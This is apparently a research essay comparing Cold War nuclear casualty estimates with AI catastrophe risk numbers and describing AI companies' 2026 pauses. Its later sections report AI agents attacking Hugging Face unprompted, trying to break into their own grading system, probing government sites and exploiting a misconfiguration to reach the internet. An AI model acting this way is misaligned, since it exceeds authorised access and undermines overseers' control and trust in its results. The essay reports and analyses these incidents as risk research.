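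This is the closest thing in history to a test of what publication does, because scientists inside and outside government had much the same finding at the same time. The public paper led to questions from Congress, research in both superpowers and years of argument. The public didn't learn of the Livermore study for about four decades.

Much of the scientific criticism was justified. The 1983 paper used a simple climate model that left out the winds and the warming effect of the oceans. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in *Foreign Affairs* that a three-dimensional model gave much milder cooling, though still enough to threaten harvests. The same year GAO's *Nuclear Winter*, a review by Congress's auditors, called the theory plausible but found large uncertainties about the war itself, the fires and the climate models. Other attacks were weaker.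 Reason's *Nuclear Winter* compared the prediction with earlier alarms about overpopulation and industrial chemicals, but even if those alarms were wrong, that is not evidence about how much smoke a burning city produces.

The Pentagon told Congress in March 1985 that nuclear winter was possible but too uncertain to justify a change in policy, and it treated the danger as a further argument for deterrence and missile defense. That September the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* described a study for the department, not official policy, that raised questions about civil defense, strategy and the choice of targets. A government study in 1988 predicted "severe disruption" of food supplies, according to the National Security Archive. Officials accepted that the danger might be real, and they responded by funding more research.

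### What Reagan and Gorbachev said

Scientists have often claimed a larger effect. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, the physicist Tegmark (2015) wrote that both Reagan and Gorbachev called nuclear winter research a major factor in the deep arms cuts they began in the 1980s, but he cited no statement by either.

There is good evidence that Reagan knew about the research at the time. In February 1985, in a remark included in Retro Report's documentary on nuclear winter, he said that "a great many reputable scientists" were warning that a nuclear war would have no winner, because "we would wipe out the Earth as we know it". But he had been saying publicly since April 1982, more than a year before the *Science* paper, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", so the research gave him another reason for a view he already held. He had also seen *The Day After*, a television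 film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, in October 1983, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed".

The evidence about Gorbachev comes mostly from years after his decisions. In a 2000 interview, he said that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. His statement deserves some weight, because he had more influence over the cuts than almost anyone and no obvious reason to invent it. But he was remembering decisions from about 15 years earlier, and he had other motives for making them, including the cost of the arms race to a failing economy and the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in 1986. An American intelligence study from December 1984, reproduced in The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), found that Soviet leaders' private views were "not known", and Gorbachev did not take power until the following March.

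The timing of the cuts also leaves unclear whether the paper influenced them. The world's arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and had fallen to just over 12,000 by early 2026, according to El Heraldo de Saltillo's *Arsenal nuclear mundial podría crecer por primera vez* (2026). The decline began three years after the paper, which is consistent with the paper having contributed to it. But research on nuclear winter largely died down after the Cold War, while governments went on dismantling weapons through the 1990s, so they evidently didn't need the estimate to keep cutting once they were no longer enemies.

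### Five billion deaths

Scientists returned to the subject in the 2000s, at first because India and Pakistan were building up their arsenals. Tegmark describes a newer model of a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, in which 150 million tons of smoke cooled much of the main farmland of North America, Europe, Russia and China by about 20°C for two summers. About half the cooling remained after ten years.

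In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that more than 5 billion people would starve after a war between the United States and Russia. Burr sets this figure beside the government's Cold War estimates. It is over eight times the 600 million that Ellsberg remembered, and most of the dead would be in countries that nobody had attacked. The calculation assumed that international food trade would stop, which is plausible after such a war but removes one of the main ways hungry countries could avoid famine.

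In theory, this kind of estimate should restrain leaders more than any other. The officials who argued against starting a nuclear war usually cited deaths on their own side, which depended on how many enemy weapons survived. By this estimate, a country that destroyed its enemy without suffering any retaliation would still starve, and Tegmark borrows the phrase "self-assured destruction" to describe this. A president who believed the estimate would have a reason not to strike first even against an enemy who couldn't respond.

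Governments have shown little sign of reasoning this way. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory writes that their interest in nuclear winter "has remained low", judging by public information. They have some excuse, because the estimates are so uncertain. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), which announces a Stanford lecture by Toon, who co-wrote the 1983 paper, says that estimates of deaths "range from none to Earth's population". Deaths from famine are harder to compute than deaths from blast and burns, because they depend on the targets, how much there is to burn, how much smoke rises, how much of it the rain removes, the climate and the crops.

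Congress ordered a study of these uncertainties in 2021, and the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons paid for it. The resulting National Academies report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), examined four scenarios, from a single explosion to large exchanges, but left out fallout. It found major gaps in knowledge at every step from the explosion to its effects on society, and recommended that American agencies support systematic comparisons of the models. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, it also called for less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes. This is sensible scientific advice, but like the government's response in the 1980s, it leads to more research without changing the war plan.

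### The United Nations panel

In 2024, Ireland and New Zealand proposed that the United Nations appoint independent scientists to study the effects of nuclear war for the first time since the 1980s. On 1 November a committee of the General Assembly approved the proposal by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions. Britain, France and Russia voted against it, China voted in favor, and the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024) reported that Britain and France had lobbied their NATO allies to vote no. At least eight of those allies voted yes, according to UNA-UK.

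Britain explained its vote by saying that everyone already knew the facts. In *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, its ambassador, Riley, said a panel "could not produce 'new' evidence" and could not bring disarmament closer. He also objected to the panel's vague aims and cost. Reaching Critical Will, which campaigns for disarmament, took the opposition as proof that nuclear-armed states wanted to keep the information from the public.

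Neither argument is convincing. The National Academies listed important questions that scientists couldn't yet answer, so new evidence was possible. But a government that publicly calls the consequences devastating isn't hiding the main point. Britain had better reason to doubt that more knowledge would lead to disarmament, since the earlier estimates had done so little. China voted for the panel while enlarging its own arsenal, which supports that doubt.

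The full General Assembly created the panel on 24 December 2024. The panel has 21 members and must report to the Assembly in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). In *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*, the UN's disarmament chief, Nakamitsu (2026), counted 20 members in April 2026 and said they had first met the previous September. The panel had a session scheduled in Geneva for mid-September 2026.

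Its report will arrive at a bad time for arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. That September, El Heraldo de Saltillo reported that the world's nuclear stockpile was expected to grow for the first time since the Cold War. Governments have let this happen even though an estimate of 5 billion deaths has been public for four years.

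### Did openness change policy or only the debate?

The test ban is the only case here in which published estimates probably helped change what governments did. Unlike a future war, fallout from tests was already harming people, including the governments' own citizens, and governments could remove most of the danger without giving up any weapons. In the Schlesinger dispute and the nuclear winter debate, an official who took the estimates seriously would have had to abandon a strategy or a large part of the arsenal.

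Secret estimates sometimes had a more direct influence than published ones. The NESC's 1963 briefing persuaded Kennedy that striking first offered no advantage, and there is no equally clear record of a published estimate changing a president's mind. The briefing answered a question he was asking and came from people whose job was to advise him. A scientist publishing in a journal had to reach the president through Congress, the press or public opinion, and officials could challenge the result at every stage.

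Publication was much better than secrecy at exposing bad assumptions. The Pentagon didn't consider a Soviet attack designed to destroy missiles until the Wiesner panel got it to, and other climate scientists found the weaknesses in the 1983 paper within three years. But correction could slow a policy response. Each round of criticism left nuclear winter better understood but still uncertain, and officials who didn't want to change the war plan could reasonably ask for another study.

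## What numbers exist for AI catastrophe, and how do they differ from nuclear casualty estimates?

Most published numbers about AI catastrophe are estimates of the probability that AI will kill everyone, kill a large part of humanity, or permanently take control away from people. Few include an estimated number of deaths, which was all the Joint Chiefs' 1961 replies contained. Some researchers instead calculate expected losses from a particular harm, such as cyberattacks, and AI companies publish measurements of what their models can do.

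### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the group published its latest results in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. It invited 19,874 people who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

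The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the 2023 survey. The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about an eighth, so opinion may not have shifted much. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a fairly small share of them move up.

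The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Results can depend heavily on who answers. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered nearly the same question before the speakers began, and their mean answer was 50.5 percent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the opposite bias in expert surveys, because they may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

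The answers also depend on how the question is worded. The researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't expect them to be able to take over every occupation until 2098. These two answers seem hard to reconcile. Answers to the extinction question were more consistent across its three versions, with an overall mean of 18.2 percent.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in an earlier round and regretted it, objected that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it is important to know whether most researchers consider the risk a concern. She also argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings. Her defense is reasonable,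 but even a well-run survey can only show what researchers believe, not that they have any special ability to predict extinction.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes another survey, which let researchers name their own worries. Only 3 percent named existential risk as their main worry. This is consistent with AI Impacts' findings, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry more about disinformation.

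Despite the 10 percent median, as many researchers preferred faster progress as slower in December 2024 (34 percent each). Opinion may have changed since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 areas of risk. In 18 of them, the experts thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continued. The study's examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These differ greatly in severity, since a single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. Together, the answers imply that on average at least 1.8 of the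 18 areas would produce a catastrophe within five years (18 × 0.1). That may be plausible for financial losses, but much less so for a million deaths.

### Forecasting panels and company insiders

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, members of the public and forecasters with good records, then scores their predictions as events unfold. In late spring 2026 it asked about the probability of AI causing a disaster that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, calls the institute's surveys the best attempt to forecast AI that its authors know of. The article concludes that AI probably won't kill everyone, but that the odds are disturbingly high.

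Scoring gives forecasters a reason to be careful, but it can't show who is right about extinction. Nobody would be left to score a correct prediction, and a person who gave a 5 percent chance already expects no disaster. The only available check is how forecasters do on nearer events, and forecasters disagree about those too. In 2025 a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 percent.

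A forecast's meaning can also change when it is published. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked its panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute's report at first presented as the probability of that path. The institute restored the original wording after a critic objected, according to an update to its *Introducing LEAP*. The two measures differ because a panelist could be sure that 23 percent of the panel would say this without believing that AI would follow a rapid path.

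In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of the company's safety research teams, then wrote that he put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 percent "within the next decade". A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gave the period as "this decade", which is less than half as long.

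Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, told the BBC the same week that 10 percent within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that extinction was "the most likely outcome".

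The number 10 percent comes up often, but the estimates are not independent, so the repetition is weaker evidence than it may seem. Hinton was judging a figure already in the news. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The models had probably learned from text that included the published surveys, so their agreement adds very little evidence.

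### Models of particular harms

Some researchers try to calculate a risk from its parts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated the yearly losses from nine kinds of cyberattack, including phishing and ransomware. They multiplied together the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. They did this for attackers without AI, then for attackers whose AI could solve increasingly hard test problems.

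An attack usually takes several steps, and all of them have to work. In a made-up case with five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of working if the one before it did, the attack succeeds 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). If AI raises each chance to 90 percent, the attack succeeds 59 percent of the time, which nearly doubles the expected loss. A modest error in the estimated chance of each step could change the expected loss just as much.

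The group approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate how much AI would help in one of the scenarios, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. To cover all nine scenarios, the group had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts. The real experts expected AI to increase the ransomware risk much more than the simulated ones did, sometimes over ten times as much.

The best AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two. The researchers attributed the reductions partly to unrealistically narrow ranges from the simulated experts, and they advised against using their exact numbers to make decisions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, defends asking experts for estimates by pointing out that the nuclear power industry does it too.

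These results are in dollars. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) comes closer to a nuclear casualty estimate. It scores AI models on how much they could help someone make a biological weapon by estimating the chance that each step in a model's answer would work, multiplying those chances together, and weighting the result by the casualties expected from such a weapon. The casualty figures come from historical data, which may be as poor a guide to a new weapon as Hiroshima was to the hydrogen bomb.

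AI companies usually measure their models' abilities instead of harm. They set capability thresholds, levels of measured ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects some of their recent measurements of how useful AI is in AI research. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. Anthropic's researchers also judged that Mythos made them about four times as productive, though according to the paper this is probably too high.

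These measurements are more reliable than a survey because other people can repeat some of the tests. They resemble nuclear weapons tests, which measured how powerful a bomb was but not how many people it would kill. Nuclear planners then used a bomb's power to estimate deaths. AI companies have no equivalent step, and Murray and colleagues complain that without one, nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk.

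### The calculation about igniting the atmosphere

The atomic bomb project did face a possible disaster that nobody wanted. Before the first test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. They worried that nitrogen nuclei in the heated air would fuse and release enough energy to spread the reaction. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, writes that an analysis by Emil Konopinski and others "fairly definitively refuted the possibility".

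The best-known number connected with this work was probably made up. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. He told her that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent found no such figure in the analysis, nor anything Compton could have derived one from. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist at Los Alamos, about the number. Bethe thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

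In 2025 Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a copy of a Guardian report on the proposal, gives Compton's odds as one in three million, one-ninth of the figure in Kent's account. Tegmark's own estimate for a highly advanced AI was 90 percent, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations*. He wants several companies to calculate the constant by an agreed method because he thinks a shared result would create political pressure for safety.

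Tegmark is right that a company planning to build such a system should have to justify its confidence. The physicists at Los Alamos could argue from the known laws governing the reaction that no plausible explosion would set it off. But no comparable theory predicts whether an AI will stay under control, so a company could only estimate the probability of disaster, and two companies following the same procedure could get very different answers.

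Calculations based on physics can also fail. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes the 1954 test that dropped fallout on the Marshall Islands. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15.

### What each kind of number counts

The table compares the Joint Chiefs' 1961 estimate with most estimates of AI catastrophe.

| | Joint Chiefs, 1961 | Most AI estimates |
|---|---|---|
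| Question | How many people will die if commanders carry out this plan? | How likely is a catastrophe? |
| Probability of the event | Left out | The answer |
| Number of deaths | The answer | Often unstated, or a minimum |
| Basis | Target lists, weapon tests and Hiroshima death rates | Mostly personal judgment |
| Deaths and the makers' purpose | A known effect of carrying out the plan | Contrary to what the makers want |
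| Makers among the victims | Only if the enemy retaliated | Yes |

The nuclear figures also involved judgment, especially about fallout and fire. But official estimates for the Soviet Union and China in 1961 were within about 50 percent of each other. Half of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey put the risk at 10 percent or less, while Tegmark put the probability of losing control at 90 percent. They were answering somewhat different questions, but that doesn't explain the gap.

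AI estimates often leave the number of deaths unclear. People could permanently lose control of their future while most of them stayed alive, so AI Impacts' 10 percent estimate is not a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes the collapse of civilization from extinction. A disaster could kill billions of people and still leave survivors, so anyone predicting extinction has to explain what would kill the rest.

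Much of the disagreement is about that explanation. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, told Scripps News that a much smarter AI could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, thought the attempt would probably fail, because a biologist has to get every ingredient, temperature and step right. His objection is a good reason to doubt that any one attempt would succeed, but it is less reassuring if an AI could make many attempts.

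In nuclear planning, enemy deaths were part of the deterrent threat, but no AI company could see a higher chance of extinction as a success. A president could also change the war plan or refuse to order an attack, while an AI disaster might happen without anyone choosing it.

### A 5 percent chance of 8 billion deaths

The expected number of deaths from a disaster is its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill. As an illustration only, suppose AI has a 5 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected toll is 0.05 × 8 billion, or 400 million. That falls between the 1961 nuclear war estimates of roughly 300 million deaths in the Soviet Union and China and 600 million worldwide.

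The similarity is misleading because the 1961 totals are deaths if the attack took place, while the 400 million is an expected value that includes a 95 percent chance that nobody dies. If the chance of carrying out the nuclear plan had also been 5 percent, its expected toll would have been 30 million (0.05 × 600 million). The AI figure depends just as heavily on what counts as a disaster. If the disaster killed a tenth of humanity instead of everyone, a 5 percent chance of it would mean 40 million expected deaths.

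Kent used the same multiplication in a debate about a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some physicists had speculated that the collider might create a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. One group calculated that the chance was less than 2 in 100 million, which it called "safe and stringent". Kent pointed out that with 6 billion people then alive, the expected toll could be as high as 120. He thought nobody would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a panel on the subject at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd".

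Kent answered that sensible people avoid large gambles, which is why they buy insurance. He argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the expected number of deaths happening for certain, and worse if future generations count. By that reasoning, a 5 percent chance of extinction is at least as bad as 400 million certain deaths. People can reject this moral judgment, but they should then explain why so many lives matter less when everyone shares the risk.

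People may still find the gamble easier to accept. With a 5 percent risk, the most likely result is no catastrophe, so a developer can take the risk and expect everyone to live. The officers who planned the 1961 attack could not expect everyone in their target cities to survive it.

Self-interest should have the opposite effect. When Cold War officials argued against starting a war, they gave much more weight to deaths on their own side. An AI that killed everyone would kill its makers and their families, so 400 million expected deaths from AI should be more persuasive than the same number in a foreign country.

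But a person who expects someone else to build the technology anyway may think stopping would achieve little. If one company's decision to stop reduced the risk from 5 percent to 4.9 percent, it would prevent 8 million expected deaths, but the company would bear the whole cost of stopping. It could also never confirm that it had saved anyone, whereas a president who refused to order the nuclear attack would know he had prevented it.

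The expected benefits also matter. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. The example works partly because five minutes is worth so little, and someone who expects AI to cure major diseases would not accept the comparison. Kent replied to a similar argument about the collider that benefits can justify a risk but can't make it negligible. Unlike the taxi passengers, most of the people at risk from AI also have no say in whether to take the risk.

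### Is it worth calculating?

Kent's collider case shows that publishing a number can open a safety claim to criticism. Another group of physicists had described a risk of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew the claim and stopped saying what risk would be acceptable. He would have had much less to criticize if they had written only that the experiment was safe. The correction didn't stop the collider, though. Kent understood that the US government had approved it partly because of the original paper, and he knew of no effort to seek approval again.

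People can also use numbers to compare dangers. British rules for nuclear waste required the yearly risk of serious harm to be below about one in a million, for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent calculated that a consistent limit for human extinction would be a yearly risk below 1 in 10¹⁵. Perhaps no technology could meet that standard, but the comparison shows how much more risk people are willing to consider for AI.

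Murray and colleagues hope regulators will eventually limit expected harm instead of model capabilities. Setting such a limit also requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is not a technical question. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to pursue American leadership in AI.

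Insurers need numbers to calculate their expected losses. *Dark Speculation* (2025) starts from a standard insurance model in which losses occur at random times and vary in size. The average yearly loss is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event. An event that happens once in 50 years and costs $10 billion adds $200 million a year to expected losses. Insurers have no record of either number for an AI catastrophe, and they don't know what the event would look like.

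The main argument against estimating the probability of AI catastrophe is that forecasters normally begin with how often something has happened in similar cases, and they can't agree on what AI is similar to. Comparing it to earlier technologies suggests a low risk, since none has wiped out humanity, while comparing it to the arrival of a more capable species suggests a higher one, since many species have died out that way. A forecaster can defend either comparison, and the choice largely determines the estimate.

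Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Predictions of extinction within ten years hardly meet that test, because the only decisive result would come too late. But a company's claim that its AI is safe has the same weakness, so her objection isn't a reason to believe the company instead.

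A precise number can also hide how little anyone knows. People have quoted Compton's three in a million for more than 60 years, apparently without a calculation behind it. People who want a particular answer can usually find a number to support it. They can raise the alarm about AI by quoting the mean of AI Impacts' survey, 18.3 percent, or play down the danger by quoting the 3 percent who named extinction as their main worry. At Brookhaven, the physicists' revised limits on the risk ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion, depending on their assumptions.

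Cyberattacks are a better place to start than extinction, because they happen often enough for researchers to compare their estimates with real losses. Researchers who model extinction will never be able to make that comparison, but they can still publish their assumptions, as Compton never did, so that critics can test each step.

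## Have those numbers changed what AI companies and governments do?

By May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies had said publicly that their technology might cause human extinction, but they did little to slow down until 2026. That year OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, restricted one model and held back others. The table lists what apparently prompted each change.

| Date (2026) | Company | Change | Apparent trigger |
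|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Dropped a pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards | Competition |
| February to June | Anthropic | Held back its Mythos model | Probably the model's abilities |
| August | OpenAI | Paused work on its Astra model that missed new security requirements | Measured ability |
| August | OpenAI | Announced a two-week pause in some training | Incident |
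| August | Anthropic | Reported a pause in riskier training and outside security tests | Incidents |
| September | OpenAI | Limited access to Astra's full hacking abilities | Measured ability |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models | Incident |
| September | OpenAI | Shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of behavior |
| October | OpenAI | Ended live internet access in training its most advanced models | Incidents |
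| November | Anthropic | Announced a delay in training its next model | A higher standard it set for itself |

No stated probability of catastrophe appears to have triggered any of these changes. The probabilities may still have made the people in charge more willing to act when something else happened.

### Three years of warnings

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from technology, asked companies in an open letter to stop training the most powerful models for at least six months. No leading company announced such a pause. Two months later Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no probability and no request for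 a particular action.

Some of the people building AI later gave their own estimates of the risk. Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, said in 2024 that AI had perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of ending humanity. In September 2025 Amodei said at an Axios event that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Both men's companies continued to build more powerful models.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a serious argument, because however likely disaster is, a delay reduces the risk only if someone uses the time well. But he also wrote that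 slowing down now would give society time for public debate, and a pause in 2023 could have done that too.

Amodei repeated his warnings in January 2026 in a 19,000-word essay in which, according to Semafor, he called disaster plausible but not inevitable. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi said the essay was good in many ways but pointed out that Amodei ended by committing Anthropic to the race, arguing that others would go ahead anyway.

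A month later Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to press reports at the time, the new version said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This weakened Anthropic's main promise to stop. Five months earlier, its chief executive had put the chance of a very bad outcome at one in four.

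In June Anthropic said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" because the latest models were beginning to show signs that they could escape human control. But it warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, had already called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would never agree.

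Anthropic delayed a valuable release during these months, even though it had just stopped promising to pause. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of its lead, according to Tech Trenches. The hold began before any of the incidents that the companies disclosed that summer, so it is the best example of restraint without a prior incident.

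### Astra reaches the "critical" level

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on capability thresholds. A model reaches that level if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, although the assessment was preliminary.

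OpenAI had decided in advance which test result would require a response, and it responded when its tests came close to that result. A casualty estimate could have worked the same way in nuclear planning, but the record shows no preset limit on deaths for the planners in Omaha.

But the threshold did not stop the release. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as critical. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported the same day that a broad release was coming soon, but that only a limited group of testers would have access to the model's full power. The framework allows this because OpenAI can respond to an unacceptable risk by adding safeguards as well as by delaying a model. The measurement restricted Astra's use more than its development.

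OpenAI may also have been more cautious because some of its other models had attacked another company less than a month before it announced its concern about Astra. It pointed out that Astra had not taken part in the attack. OpenAI had followed the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology, so it might have acted even without the attack. But nobody can tell how strictly it would have treated a preliminary result in that case.

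OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different reason. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved its planned October release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, listed the model as one the company was holding back while it worked to meet its safety standards.

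This second decision went further than the first, because the public got no version of the model. The tests also checked whether the model stayed within its limits, which is some evidence of whether it would do damage that nobody had asked for. Such tests come closer to the danger that most worries people who predict extinction than tests of hacking ability do, since those show only how much damage a model could do.

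### The attack on Hugging Face and the pauses that followed

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking part in a security test, and nobody had asked them to attack the company. According to Amodei, individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to break into the system that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

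On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training to make sure the technology was safe (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety work. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI did not start its largest planned training run until 28 August.

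Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organizations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. At the end of August the company reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training in September for the second time in three months. KQED's headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, links the pause to agents that had examined government websites in unexpected ways. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek news report, attributes it to a model that exploited an incorrect setting to reach the internet on 20 September. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* dates what seems to be the same event to 2 September. The later date is more likely, because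 InfoCom reports that training then stopped for the rest of the month. OpenAI resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted about 11 days.

When OpenAI resumed, it changed how it trained its most advanced models. They now work with stored copies of web pages and simulated websites, without access to the live internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape these environments so it can find weaknesses. It notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity linked to its agents. On 23 October, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, announced that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system.

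Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had questioned whether the added safety of these precautions would justify the burden for a company acting alone. He told Fortune that cutting data centers off from the internet would essentially require moving research teams into them, "in Iowa" or elsewhere. InfoCom reports, however, that Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy.

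The companies' responses to the incidents are the best evidence that anything changed their conduct. OpenAI acted within weeks, named the attack as a reason, and fixed the specific things that had gone wrong. In its November account, it said that the attack showed why it should not rely on closed environments alone, and that it now monitors its most advanced models in most settings. In the historical record, few Cold War casualty estimates are tied so clearly to a change.

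Incidents work better than probabilities partly because engineers can see from an incident what to repair. If models misuse the internet, a company can cut off their access. An engineer who believes there is a 10 percent chance of extinction still has to guess which part of the system is dangerous.

But a company that waits for incidents can learn only from those that people survive. This would be enough if dangerous models always failed in small ways first, but nobody knows whether they will. Amodei partly recognized the problem when he asked every leading AI company to act as though the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it.

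### A delay without an incident

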